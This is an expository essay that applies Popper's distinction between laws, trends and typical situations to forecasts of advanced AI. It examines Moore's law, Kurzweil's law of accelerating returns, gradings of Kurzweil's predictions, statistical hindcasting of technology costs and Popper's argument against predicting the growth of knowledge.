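# Laws, trends and typical situations as ways to forecast advanced AI

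## Three forms a forecast can take

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, cover what the systems will be able to do and what harm they may cause. Forecasters argue in different ways. Some appeal to a universal law, a statement that a certain result follows whenever and wherever certain conditions hold. Some extend a trend, a statement that a quantity has been changing in a certain direction or at a certain rate over a certain period. Others explain how and why situations of a given type usually unfold, and expect the next one to go the same way.

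The division comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher best known for the view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. He developed the division for history and the social sciences and did not apply it to AI forecasts. AI forecasters seldom use his vocabulary and rarely apply the division themselves, so the labels given to forecasts below are usually not the forecasters' own.

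The form matters because the same prediction can fail for different reasons, depending on whether it rests on a law, a trend or a typical situation. Suppose someone expects AI systems to do a month of office work unaided within five years. If the forecast rests on a law, a single counterexample refutes the law. If it rests on a trend, it fails when whatever kept the trend going runs out. If it rests on an account of how companies behave under competition, it fails when the companies turn out to be in a different situation.

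### Laws

The best-known account of how laws support forecasts began as an account of how historians explain. In 1942 the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel argued that explanation has one logical structure in physics and history alike: the explainer derives the event from general laws together with statements of fact. The philosopher William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, a book-length attack on this view, called it the covering law model, because the explainer brings each case under a law that "covers" it. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) reproduces the schema, which in outline runs:

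Certain events (C₁, …, Cₙ) occurred at certain times and places, and certain universal hypotheses (L₁, …, Lₖ) hold. Therefore, the event in question (E) occurred.

Hempel added two requirements. Evidence must reasonably confirm both groups of premises, and E must follow from them by logic alone.

Popper, who claimed to have had the idea first, illustrated it with a breaking thread in *The Poverty of Historicism*, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. The laws are that every thread of a given material and thickness breaks beyond a certain weight, and that for this kind of thread the weight is one pound. The initial condition is that somebody hangs two pounds on a thread of this kind. It follows that the thread breaks.

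The same derivation predicts the thread's break beforehand and explains it afterward. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, accordingly described a single deductive structure for explanation and prediction. But the laws alone predict very little, because no law about threads implies that anybody will hang two pounds on this one.

Many true generalisations are not laws. The philosopher John Roberts gives two examples in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences*. Every sphere of solid gold is very plausibly less than a kilometre across, yet no known law rules out a bigger one. All seawater is salty, and a biologist can use that fact to explain the physiology of sea creatures, but a slightly different history of the early earth would have made it false without breaking any law of nature. Laws are more robust than this. Forecasters would like to have them because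 they can hold a law fixed while working out what would happen in circumstances that have never arisen. A law may also be statistical. An atom of uranium-238 has a probability of one half of decaying within 4.5 billion years, so a physicist can forecast roughly what share of a sample will decay, though not which atoms. Roberts concluded that the social sciences have no laws, but he did not think this made them less scientific.

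Outside fundamental physics, most law-like generalisations come with a proviso. A ceteris paribus law (Latin for "other things being equal") holds only while other relevant conditions stay the same. A standard example is that when demand for a product rises and supply stays constant, the price rises. Earman and Roberts (1999) object that this is too strong, because the price would not rise in many possible situations, such as under a legal price ceiling. Adding "unless something interferes" answers that objection, but if nobody can list the interferences before the test, scientists can relabel any result that contradicts the law as an interference afterwards.

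Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, defended the proviso against this charge. His main example is the chemical law that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby breaks this law because chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random in the crystal, and some long-chain molecules break it because their chains vary in length. Chemists who understand why these are exceptions can argue sensibly about whether a new substance, such as DNA, is an exception of the same sort. The proviso therefore has a definite meaning even though nobody has written out a full list of exceptions. Lange contrasts this with the empty proviso of a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. The runner fails in good health on a dry track, then blames the fact that the race fell on the third Sunday in March.

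Lange's defence works best in a mature science, where practitioners already share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance. Forecasters have much less shared understanding of a technology that is only a few years old, so Earman and Roberts's worry has more force there. In practice, forecasters can answer it by naming the expected disturbances before the results come in.

A ceteris paribus law also holds only within a range of conditions. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant (PV = k). The physicists who discovered it did not know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause departures from it, but they knew it was reliable enough at fairly low pressures and high temperatures for purposes that tolerate some error. The "scaling laws" of AI, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or training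 computation, may also hold only within a range.

### Trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, Popper attacked the belief that social science can discover a law of history and use it to predict the future. He called this belief historicism and thought it rested on confusing trends with laws.

Popper held that a trend is a historical fact about a particular stretch of time. In passages reprinted by Farnam Street, he wrote that the evolution of life on earth and the development of a society are each a unique process, and that a description of such a process is a single historical statement, however regular the process looks. A law has to be tested on new instances, and there are none for a process that happens only once. For example, someone who had only ever watched one caterpillar grow, however carefully, could not foresee that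 it would turn into a butterfly.

A little arithmetic shows what carrying a trend forward involves. Suppose a quantity has doubled every d months, so that t months after a starting value Q₀ it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of 12 months, the formula gives a 32-fold increase over the next five years. If the doubling time lengthens to 24 months right after the last measurement, the increase is less than six-fold. Both futures fit every measurement so far, and the formula gives no reason to expect one over the other. The forecaster must therefore also assume that whatever sustained the growth will continue to sustain it.

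Popper accepted that trends exist and can be explained. Laws and persisting conditions can together explain a trend, just as laws and a weight explain why the thread breaks. The trend then lasts as long as the conditions do, and the conditions may themselves be trends. His example is the tendency Marx described for the means of production, such as factories and machines, to accumulate. One would hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and a population may shrink for reasons unrelated to economics. Popper thought Marx and the other historicists went wrong by treating such tendencies as "absolute trends", which depend on no conditions. Likewise, a forecaster who extends the growth in computing power used to train AI is assuming that money, chips and electricity will keep arriving.

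An unexplained trend can support a short forecast. A water company that plans next year's supply from ten years of rising demand is behaving sensibly, even if nobody there can explain the rise, because conditions often persist for another year. Popper therefore overstated his case when he wrote that observing a unique process cannot help anyone foresee how it will develop. But an unexplained trend gives no reason to think it will last ten more years rather than two, and questions about advanced AI tend to require longer forecasts.

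### Conditional predictions and prophecies

Popper therefore distinguished two kinds of claim about the future. A conditional prediction has the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". A prophecy, in his use of the word, is an unconditional prediction of the course of history. He thought that scientists make conditional predictions and historicists make prophecies.

Most forecasts in public debate look unconditional because they come with a date. To get a date from a conditional prediction, the forecaster has to add the claim that the conditions will hold, and that claim needs its own evidence. Astronomers have such evidence for eclipses, since very little disturbs the motions of the earth and moon. In human affairs, people change the conditions all the time, sometimes because they have heard the forecast. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge,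 an argument that applies to technology in particular. Still, many dated forecasts are shorthand for conditional predictions and are not prophecies. A dated forecast counts as conditional if the forecaster can name the conditions when asked.

### Typical situations

Popper recommended that the social sciences build models of typical situations, a method he called situational analysis or situational logic. His longest treatment of it is "Models, Instruments, and Truth", a 1963 lecture published in its final form in 1994. *The Rationality Principle* (Popper, 1967) covers much of the same material more briefly.

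Popper began by separating questions about single events from questions about types of event. "When will the next lunar eclipse occur?" and "When will unemployment next rise in the Midlands?" are about single events. Asking why eclipses recur, and only at full moon, or why unemployment in the building industry goes up and down with the seasons, is asking about a type. Popper thought the theoretical social sciences could hardly ever answer questions about single events, because nobody has enough laws and initial conditions to work with. Questions about types are easier to answer. A simple model can explain eclipses, using a lamp for the sun, a small wooden earth circling it, and a smaller moon circling the earth in a tilted plane, so that a full moon brings an eclipse only sometimes. The model already includes the typical conditions, so nobody has to measure where the moon is tonight. Following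 the economist Friedrich Hayek, Popper called this kind of explanation "explanation in principle", as opposed to "explanation in detail".

The wooden planets need Newton's laws to make them move. In a model of a social situation, Popper gave that role to the rationality principle, not to a law of psychology. The principle is that people act appropriately to the situation as they see it. He called it almost empty, since all the substance lies in describing the situation. The chapter *Popperian Situational Analysis* retells his example of Richard, who wants to cross a street. The model includes the cars, the traffic signals, the rules of the road, Richard's aim of getting across and whatever he knows or has noticed. It leaves out irrelevant details, such as the Verdi he is humming. If Richard steps in front of a car, the modeller first asks what he failed to see, rather than assuming he was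 irrational.

In 1975 the philosopher Noretta Koertge condensed the method into four lines:

1. Agent A was in a situation of type C.
2. In situations of type C, the appropriate act is X.
3. Agents act appropriately to their situations.
4. So A did X.

A bank run shows how this works. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with £1,000 each. It holds £20,000 in cash and has lent out the other £80,000 for several years. Borrowers are repaying on time, so the bank is sound, but if it had to sell its loans quickly, they would fetch only £40,000. It pays depositors in the order they arrive. If they all withdrew on the same day, it could pay the first 60 in full and the other 40 would get nothing.

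A depositor hears that most of the others are on their way to withdraw (line 1). She wants to keep her savings, and anyone who arrives after the sixtieth person loses everything, so the appropriate act is to go at once (line 2). Depositors act appropriately (line 3), so she goes (line 4). The others have heard the same rumour and reason in the same way, and by evening the bank has failed. None of them intended this, and Popper regarded tracing such unintended consequences as the main task of social science. The rumour need not have been true, because the situation in line 1 includes what the depositor believes. If the depositors had believed that the others would leave their money in the bank, doing the same would have been just as appropriate, and the bank would have survived.

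This model shows a forecaster which banks are vulnerable and what would stop runs, but not which bank will fail or in what month. If the government guarantees deposits and people trust the guarantee, line 2 no longer holds. A forecaster can apply Koertge's schema to the future by changing "did" to "will do" in the last line, but line 1 then becomes a forecast too, because someone has to establish that the situation will arise. Popper wrote of "explaining, or predicting" types of event, though some commentators confine his method to explaining the past. According to *Popperian Situational Analysis*, the best such models can be expected to give tolerable accounts of past events and help in designing institutions, but never precise predictions.

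Popper held that line 3 is false, giving the counter-example of a flustered driver trying desperately to park where there are no spaces. He still considered it a good approximation, and he advised that when an explanation fails, one should blame the model of the situation rather than the principle, since more can be learned that way. The danger is that a forecaster can always redescribe the situation afterwards to fit whatever people did. Popper admitted that tests of such models are hard to find and seldom clear-cut, because a rough model will never fit exactly and it is difficult to tell roughness from error. He proposed comparing rival models to see which does better. This requires stating at least two models before the event.

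Situational models also go out of date. The regularities they describe depend on institutions, beliefs and values, as *Popperian Situational Analysis* points out, and change when those change. An argument that AI developers will cut back on safety testing because each fears being overtaken by the others is a typical-situation forecast, and it depends on whether it correctly describes what the developers want and believe. Some forecasters don't model the actors and instead reason from a reference class of past cases that they treat as similar to the new one. They face the same difficulty, since they must decide which past cases were similar in the respects that matter.

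### How much law a forecast needs

Helmer and Rescher's *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959) proposed quasi-laws, which fall between laws and trends, for fields where strict laws are scarce. A quasi-law is a generalisation that is limited to a period or setting and allows exceptions if someone can explain them. One of Lange's examples has this form: in the eighteenth-century British navy, only aristocrats were commissioned officers, except for men who were aristocrats' protégés, committed fraud, or had distinguished themselves by exceptional gallantry as ordinary sailors. This doesn't apply to today's navy, but it supports inferences about officers of that period whom no historian has yet looked up, which a bare list of known officers would not do.

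Helmer and Rescher also rejected Hempel and Popper's view that explanation and prediction always share one structure. They argued that the two share a structure in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones, where they need different kinds of evidence. A doctor may have good grounds for expecting a patient to recover and still be unable to explain the recovery. Helmer and Rescher thought this justified methods designed specifically for prediction, including the systematic use of expert judgement and simulation. If they are right, a forecast without a covering law can still be reasonable, but there must be some other reason to trust it, such as the past record of the experts or the simulation.

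Dray went further and doubted that historical explanations need covering laws at all. In his chapter *The Doctrine of Implicit Law* he considers the claim that Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies that harmed France. The historian may be relying on a law that rulers who ignore their subjects' interests become unpopular, but can admit exceptions to it and still stand by the explanation. A defender of covering laws can make the law vaguer, until it rules out almost nothing. Adding "usually" makes the law equally compatible with a king who ignored his subjects and died beloved, so it hardly explains why Louis died unpopular. Dray granted that such explanations require a law in some sense, but thought that sense too weak to interest Hempel's followers.

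Dray argued that historians explain what an individual did by reconstructing the person's reasons. His example is again Louis XIV, who eased his military pressure on Holland in 1688, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis believed that the landing would start a long civil war, as English quarrels always had, and that he could conquer Europe at leisure in the meantime. To understand the decision, we have to see that withdrawing was the right choice given those beliefs.

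This is persuasive about explanation but less useful for forecasting. A historian already knows that Louis withdrew and only has to make sense of it, but someone forecasting the withdrawal in the spring of 1688 would have needed grounds for expecting Louis to do what his reasons favoured, which is Koertge's third line. Louis himself forecast from a typical situation, the English civil war, and he was wrong because the revolution of 1688 was unexpectedly solid and of a new type.

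*Hempel after 70 years* draws a different lesson from the shortage of social laws. It argues that because generalisations about people, groups and revolutions all have exceptions, explanation should turn from regularities to mechanisms, the causal processes that produce them. It cites Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, who studied political conflict and found mechanisms such as competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement. The mechanisms combined differently in each case and led to different outcomes. Mechanisms are useful for forecasting because someone who knows the process behind a regularity can look for signs that the process is stopping, rather than having to guess when the regularity will fail.

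Anyone forecasting advanced AI therefore has to answer four questions, whichever form the forecast takes: what regularity they claim, under what conditions it holds, what mechanism produces it, and what would end it. Popper complained that historicists never asked the last question. In a passage reprinted by Farnam Street, he wrote that the historicist believes so firmly in his favourite trend that conditions under which it would disappear are unthinkable to him.

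## Moore's law and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moore's law, which is a trend despite its name, describes the growth in the number of components that manufacturers fit on a computer chip. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil treated it as one instance of a much wider "law of accelerating returns", which he applied to all technology and to the evolution of life. The idea that progress obeys a law of acceleration is older than the computer, and predictions from an early version are now easy to check.

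### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure social progress. He roughly estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then checked this rate against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a steamship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

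Adams then extended the doubling to earlier centuries for which he had no figures. He was willing to assume a doubling period of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, because he thought the choice hardly mattered if one accepted the acceleration, and he tentatively applied the same rate back to 1400. He also extended the argument from coal to the human mind, which he expected to accelerate in the same way. He described a law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", under which every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

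World coal output rose roughly sixfold over the twentieth century, whereas ten doublings would have meant a thousandfold rise. Total energy use also fell far short of the forecast, rising only about tenfold. Adams had seen this possibility, remarking in the same chapter that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth. But he couldn't explain what produced the doubling, so he couldn't say whether or when it would reach a limit.

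In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam, and supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last √300, or about 17.5 years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025, though Adams called the effect on the length of the last phase negligible.

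A worse defect is that the rule's results depend on the unit of time, which is not true of any law of nature. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so anyone counting in months would find that the electric phase lasts five years. Burich (1987) suggests that Adams was attracted by the idea of bringing man and nature under one theory. Adams left the physicists to find the right formula and told them to assign new values to the variables if the first attempt failed to fit the facts, which would let them fit almost any history.

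### What kept Moore's law going

Gordon Moore was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published "Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits" in *Electronics* magazine in April 1965. The article considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost per component. Adding components divides the chip's cost among more of them, but beyond a certain point defects ruin too many chips. The best number had been doubling about once a year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would take it from around 60 components to about 65,000. He had only a handful of data points and said he was less certain about the longer term. Other people later named the trend Moore's law.

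In 1975 Moore attributed the growth to finer features, larger chips, and cleverer layouts that wasted less of the chip's surface. He judged that little wasted surface remained to be saved, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The curve alone would have given no reason to expect this slowdown. The industry then kept roughly to the two-year pace for several decades. The revision mattered because, over twenty years, doubling every year gives about a thousand times as many components as doubling every two years.

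The trend also depended on a property of transistors that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width, it takes up half the area. If they lower the voltage in the same proportion, it also uses about half the power, even though it switches faster. A chip can then hold twice as many transistors without running hotter. This scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s, when transistors were so small that lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through them. Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip.

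Moore's law depended on money as much as physics, because each generation of factories cost more than the last and chip sales had to grow fast enough to pay for them. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that told equipment suppliers what the next generation would need and when, so the doubling was partly a plan that firms coordinated to fulfil. As costs rose, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three. In 2015 Intel, which Moore had co-founded, acknowledged that its doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) estimated that keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase that the steady trend in component counts did not show.

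Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, took a more favourable view of Moore's law. They classed it as a "non-causal model", meaning one that extends a pattern without explaining it, and proposed testing such models by imagining that history had gone differently. They could think of few plausible histories in which technological civilisation survived the last fifty years but computing did not grow exponentially, though they allowed that the law may need a free market. This supports the claim that the trend has been robust so far, but it doesn't show whether the trend can continue past a limit that applies in every history, such as the size of an atom.

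### Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end. He argued that computing would continue to grow exponentially anyway, because something else would replace the integrated circuit. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, summarise the argument from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then exponentially, and then levels off as it approaches its limits.
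2. As one technology levels off, another takes over.
3. Each new technology builds on the ones before it, so its S-curve is steeper. The whole "cascade of S-curves" adds up to steady exponential growth.
4. The same pattern runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and human technology. It leads to the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when human and artificial intelligence will merge.

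Kurzweil's main evidence for the second and third steps was the history of computing. He counted five technologies since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On his chart, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy rose through all five.

If customers will pay for faster computers, engineers have a strong reason to replace a technology that stalls, so progress in computing should outlast any particular device. But a succession of S-curves doesn't have to produce exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. Performance grows tenfold per decade if the technologies level off at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, but only linearly if they level off at 10, 20, 30 and 40. The exponential comes from assuming that each ceiling is a constant multiple of the last and that replacements arrive at regular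 intervals.

A new technology doesn't always take over when an old one reaches its limits. The cruising speed of airliners roughly tripled between the propeller planes of the mid-1930s and the jets of about 1960, to around 900 kilometres an hour, and has stayed there since. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but too few people would pay for it. Kurzweil's five computing technologies give only four successions, all in an industry with rapidly growing demand. These make a fifth succession plausible, but they don't show that successions always happen.

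The fourth step is weaker still, because it finds a law in the evolution of life, which was Popper's example of a unique process. Part of the pattern's apparent regularity also comes from how Kurzweil drew it. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, using logarithmic scales on both axes. For milestones one billion, 100 million, 10 million and one million years ago, the gaps are 900 million, 90 million and 9 million years, so the points lie on a straight line. Any list that thins out steadily with age will look much like this, and most lists do thin out, because people know and care more about recent events.

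This wider law did badly when Armstrong and colleagues applied their imaginary-history test to it. Meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years. The ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. If a law fixes the pace of evolution and human history, much of what biologists and historians believe about chance events is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues also found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and concluded that it was best read as a literary device. They treated Kurzweil's narrower claim, about exponential growth in computing, as separate and much better supported.

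Kurzweil might answer that he had offered a mechanism, since people use each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers do use computers to design computers, but this feedback speeds up progress only if the tools improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. The chip industry's growing need for researchers suggests that this is not automatic. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. Snooks is one of the few people in this debate to use Popper's term.

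### Why early data cannot settle it

Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book came from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually meets limits, so Kurzweil's exponential is the lower half of a large S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the curve would take to level off.

The data often can't decide such a dispute. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, adds a ceiling L:

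N(t) = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−t)).

The table compares pure doubling with two S-curves that start almost the same way, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 100,000.

| Year | Pure doubling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
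| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

After five years the lowest figure is 3% below the highest. If the measurements are off by 10% either way, nobody could tell the three columns apart at that point, but by year 20 they differ by a factor of about a thousand. The difference stays small until the quantity reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, when only three or four doublings remain.

This arithmetic is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts. If someone fits an S-curve to the first five years of data, the ceiling they get will depend largely on noise. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that the figure in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had presented his estimate as notional, and the example favoured his method, because a percentage of the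 population must have a ceiling somewhere. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that extrapolated trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Early in a trend, forecasters have to make that choice on grounds other than the data, such as physics or economics.

Even a rough estimate of the ceiling can be useful. In the table, raising the ceiling a hundredfold delays the levelling-off by less than seven years, because seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128. A forecaster who can estimate a physical limit only to within a factor of 100 can therefore predict to within several years when that limit will slow fast exponential growth.

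### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil made more predictions with specific dates than most futurists. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have graded its predictions for 2009 and 2019.

Kurzweil graded himself first. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an early count covering 108 predictions. A longer review by Kurzweil, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, covers all 147 of the book's predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had each volunteer work through them in random order. In a follow-up, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019, with results that appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

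| Graders | Year predicted | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early count | 2009 | 102 of 108 (94%) | 6 of 108 |
| Kurzweil, longer review | 2009 | 127 of 147 (86%) | 20 of 147 |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 228 of 531 assessments (43%) | 245 of 531 (46%) |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

In the remaining assessments, the volunteers couldn't decide. Kurzweil's own totals include predictions he considered "essentially" correct, 13 in the early count and 12 in the later one. The programmer Dan Luu, who has also graded futurists, notes that people often repeat the 86% figure. The journalist Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions for *Forbes* and, according to The New Atlantis, found most of them wrong.

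The volunteers' grades deserve more weight than Kurzweil's own, but they aren't precise. One of the nine volunteers graded all 172 statements and made almost a third of the assessments, although averaging by volunteer hardly changed the results. The graders also accepted a prediction for 2009 if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong and colleagues considered the score impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. They may be right, but there is no baseline because nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to judge the same statements.

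It is also unclear how well these scores test the law. Many of the predictions are about what people would do with computers, which doesn't follow from how fast computers would be. Several of the clearest failures for 2019 involved virtual reality, such as the predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that fully convincing touch simulation would be widely available. More computing power was not enough to make people want these things or to solve the engineering problems. Kurzweil's predictions that most lessons and meetings would take place remotely were wrong for 2019 but much closer to the truth in 2020, because of the pandemic. Armstrong and colleagues advised readers to trust his model of growing computing power more than his own judgement. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the trend continued for another twenty years.

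### The statistical case for trends

The best evidence for extrapolation comes from studies that test the same simple rule on many technologies. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik did this in "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013), using cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They fitted a rule to the data available up to a past year, used it to forecast later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting.

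The general form of Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law made slightly better forecasts than Moore's law.

Moore's law and Wright's law did almost equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 29%. The cost then halves every four years, as Moore's law would predict. The forecasts differ only if production stops growing at that rate. If growth slows, Moore's law still predicts that the cost will fall on schedule, while Wright's law predicts a slower decline because it explicitly makes progress depend on production. Neither rule shows what causes the improvement,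 since falling costs may increase production as well as result from it.

Farmer and François Lafond then asked how far such forecasts can go wrong. In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (2016) they treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from the m yearly changes observed so far. The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is then roughly

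K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term, K²τ, comes from future shocks, whose variances add up year by year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. The estimate has variance K²/m, and the same error recurs in every forecast year, so after τ years it contributes a variance of K²τ²/m.

If K is 0.2 in natural-log units and a ten-year forecast is based on ten past changes, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.89. This corresponds to a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4, in the cost. If the central forecast is that the cost will fall to a tenth of its present level, a range of one standard deviation either side runs from about 4% to 24% of the present cost. For a twenty-year forecast from the same ten changes, the factor rises to about 4.7.

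When a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, future shocks and uncertainty about the true trend contribute equally to the forecast error. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. Forecasts from a short record soon reach this point, including those based on the research organisation METR's record of how long a task AI systems can complete.

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on 53 technologies and found that, after some allowance for shocks that persist from one year to the next, it described the actual forecast errors well. This supports trends much more strongly than Kurzweil's record or a chart of milestones does, because it shows how often and how badly extrapolation has failed. But the sample favors successful technologies, since all 53 had clearly improved and long cost records exist mostly for technologies that companies found worth making for decades.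 The model also sets no limit on improvement, so a physical limit that engineers can already see should count for more than the formula. And it forecasts the cost of something people already make, which is easier than forecasting when a new kind of system will exist.

### Is the dispute about AI or about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is largely about how technology changes over long periods, rather than about technical facts. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They say both sides need to answer three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

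Strong transformationalists, such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, consider the outcome inevitable. Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was surer of the Singularity than of the process that would produce it. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely. Bostrom made it conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. In Popper's terms, which Fisher and Severini don't use here, Vinge made a prophecy and Bostrom a conditional prediction. The two are not always easy to distinguish. Bostrom later relied on surveys of AI experts for his dates, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the experts had already absorbed the idea of exponential progress from people like Vinge and Kurzweil, in which case the surveys were not independent evidence for it.

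For the third question, they picture a contest between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, accelerates if innovations do, and stays steady if the two keep pace. They think the answers to all three questions are beyond scientific proof.

That seems right for claims about the whole course of history, but too pessimistic about the next ten or twenty years. Hindcasts measure how reliable trends have been over such periods, and bottlenecks show up in the data. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. Progress can stay steady if research effort doubles over the same period, so part of the philosophical dispute depends on how long companies and governments can keep adding researchers, money and computers.

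Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about the effect of the belief itself. If enough powerful companies and states think that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, each has a reason to try to build it first, and their efforts make it more likely. Chip manufacturers and their suppliers similarly invested according to the schedule that Moore's law set. Their shared expectation helped keep the doubling going for decades, but the schedule still slipped once the next generation of chips became too difficult and expensive to make on time.

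## Popper's argument against predicting the growth of knowledge

Popper had an argument that seems to rule out any forecast that depends on future discoveries, whatever its form. This goes further than his complaint that historicists confuse trends with laws. If the argument works, nobody can forecast the long-run course of AI, which depends on what researchers will find out. Yet the doubling that Gordon Moore predicted in his revised forecast of 1975 roughly held, even though he could not have described the machines that chip makers would be using thirty years later.

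### The five steps

Popper gave the argument in the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He thought the rest of the book showed that historicism was a poor method but did not refute it, and he offered the following as the refutation:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
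3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no "theoretical history", a science of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, so it collapses.

Few people would dispute step 1. Popper considered step 2 decisive and found it convincing in itself, since people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow.

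The first two steps do not give step 3 enough support. A casino cannot predict a single spin of its roulette wheel, but it can forecast the wheel's yearly takings fairly closely because wins and losses even out over many spins. Discoveries sometimes even out in the same way. Moore's forecast held because many improvements, few of which he could have described, added up to a steady rate. But this averaging fails if one discovery matters more than all the others together.

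### The proof

Popper accepted that his short defence of step 2 was not a proof. He published a proof in 1982, in *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, quotes his conclusion that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

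Popper's argument, roughly, concerns a hypothetical machine that never makes a mistake and has all the true laws of nature and an exact description of its own present state. At nine o'clock someone asks it what it will have printed by ten. That depends on the calculations it performs in the meantime, which are the ones needed to answer this question. The machine therefore has to work out every step of its own calculations, which takes at least as long as performing them. It can't answer before ten, which is too late for a prediction. A shortcut would not help, because the machine would have to predict the steps of the shortcut too.

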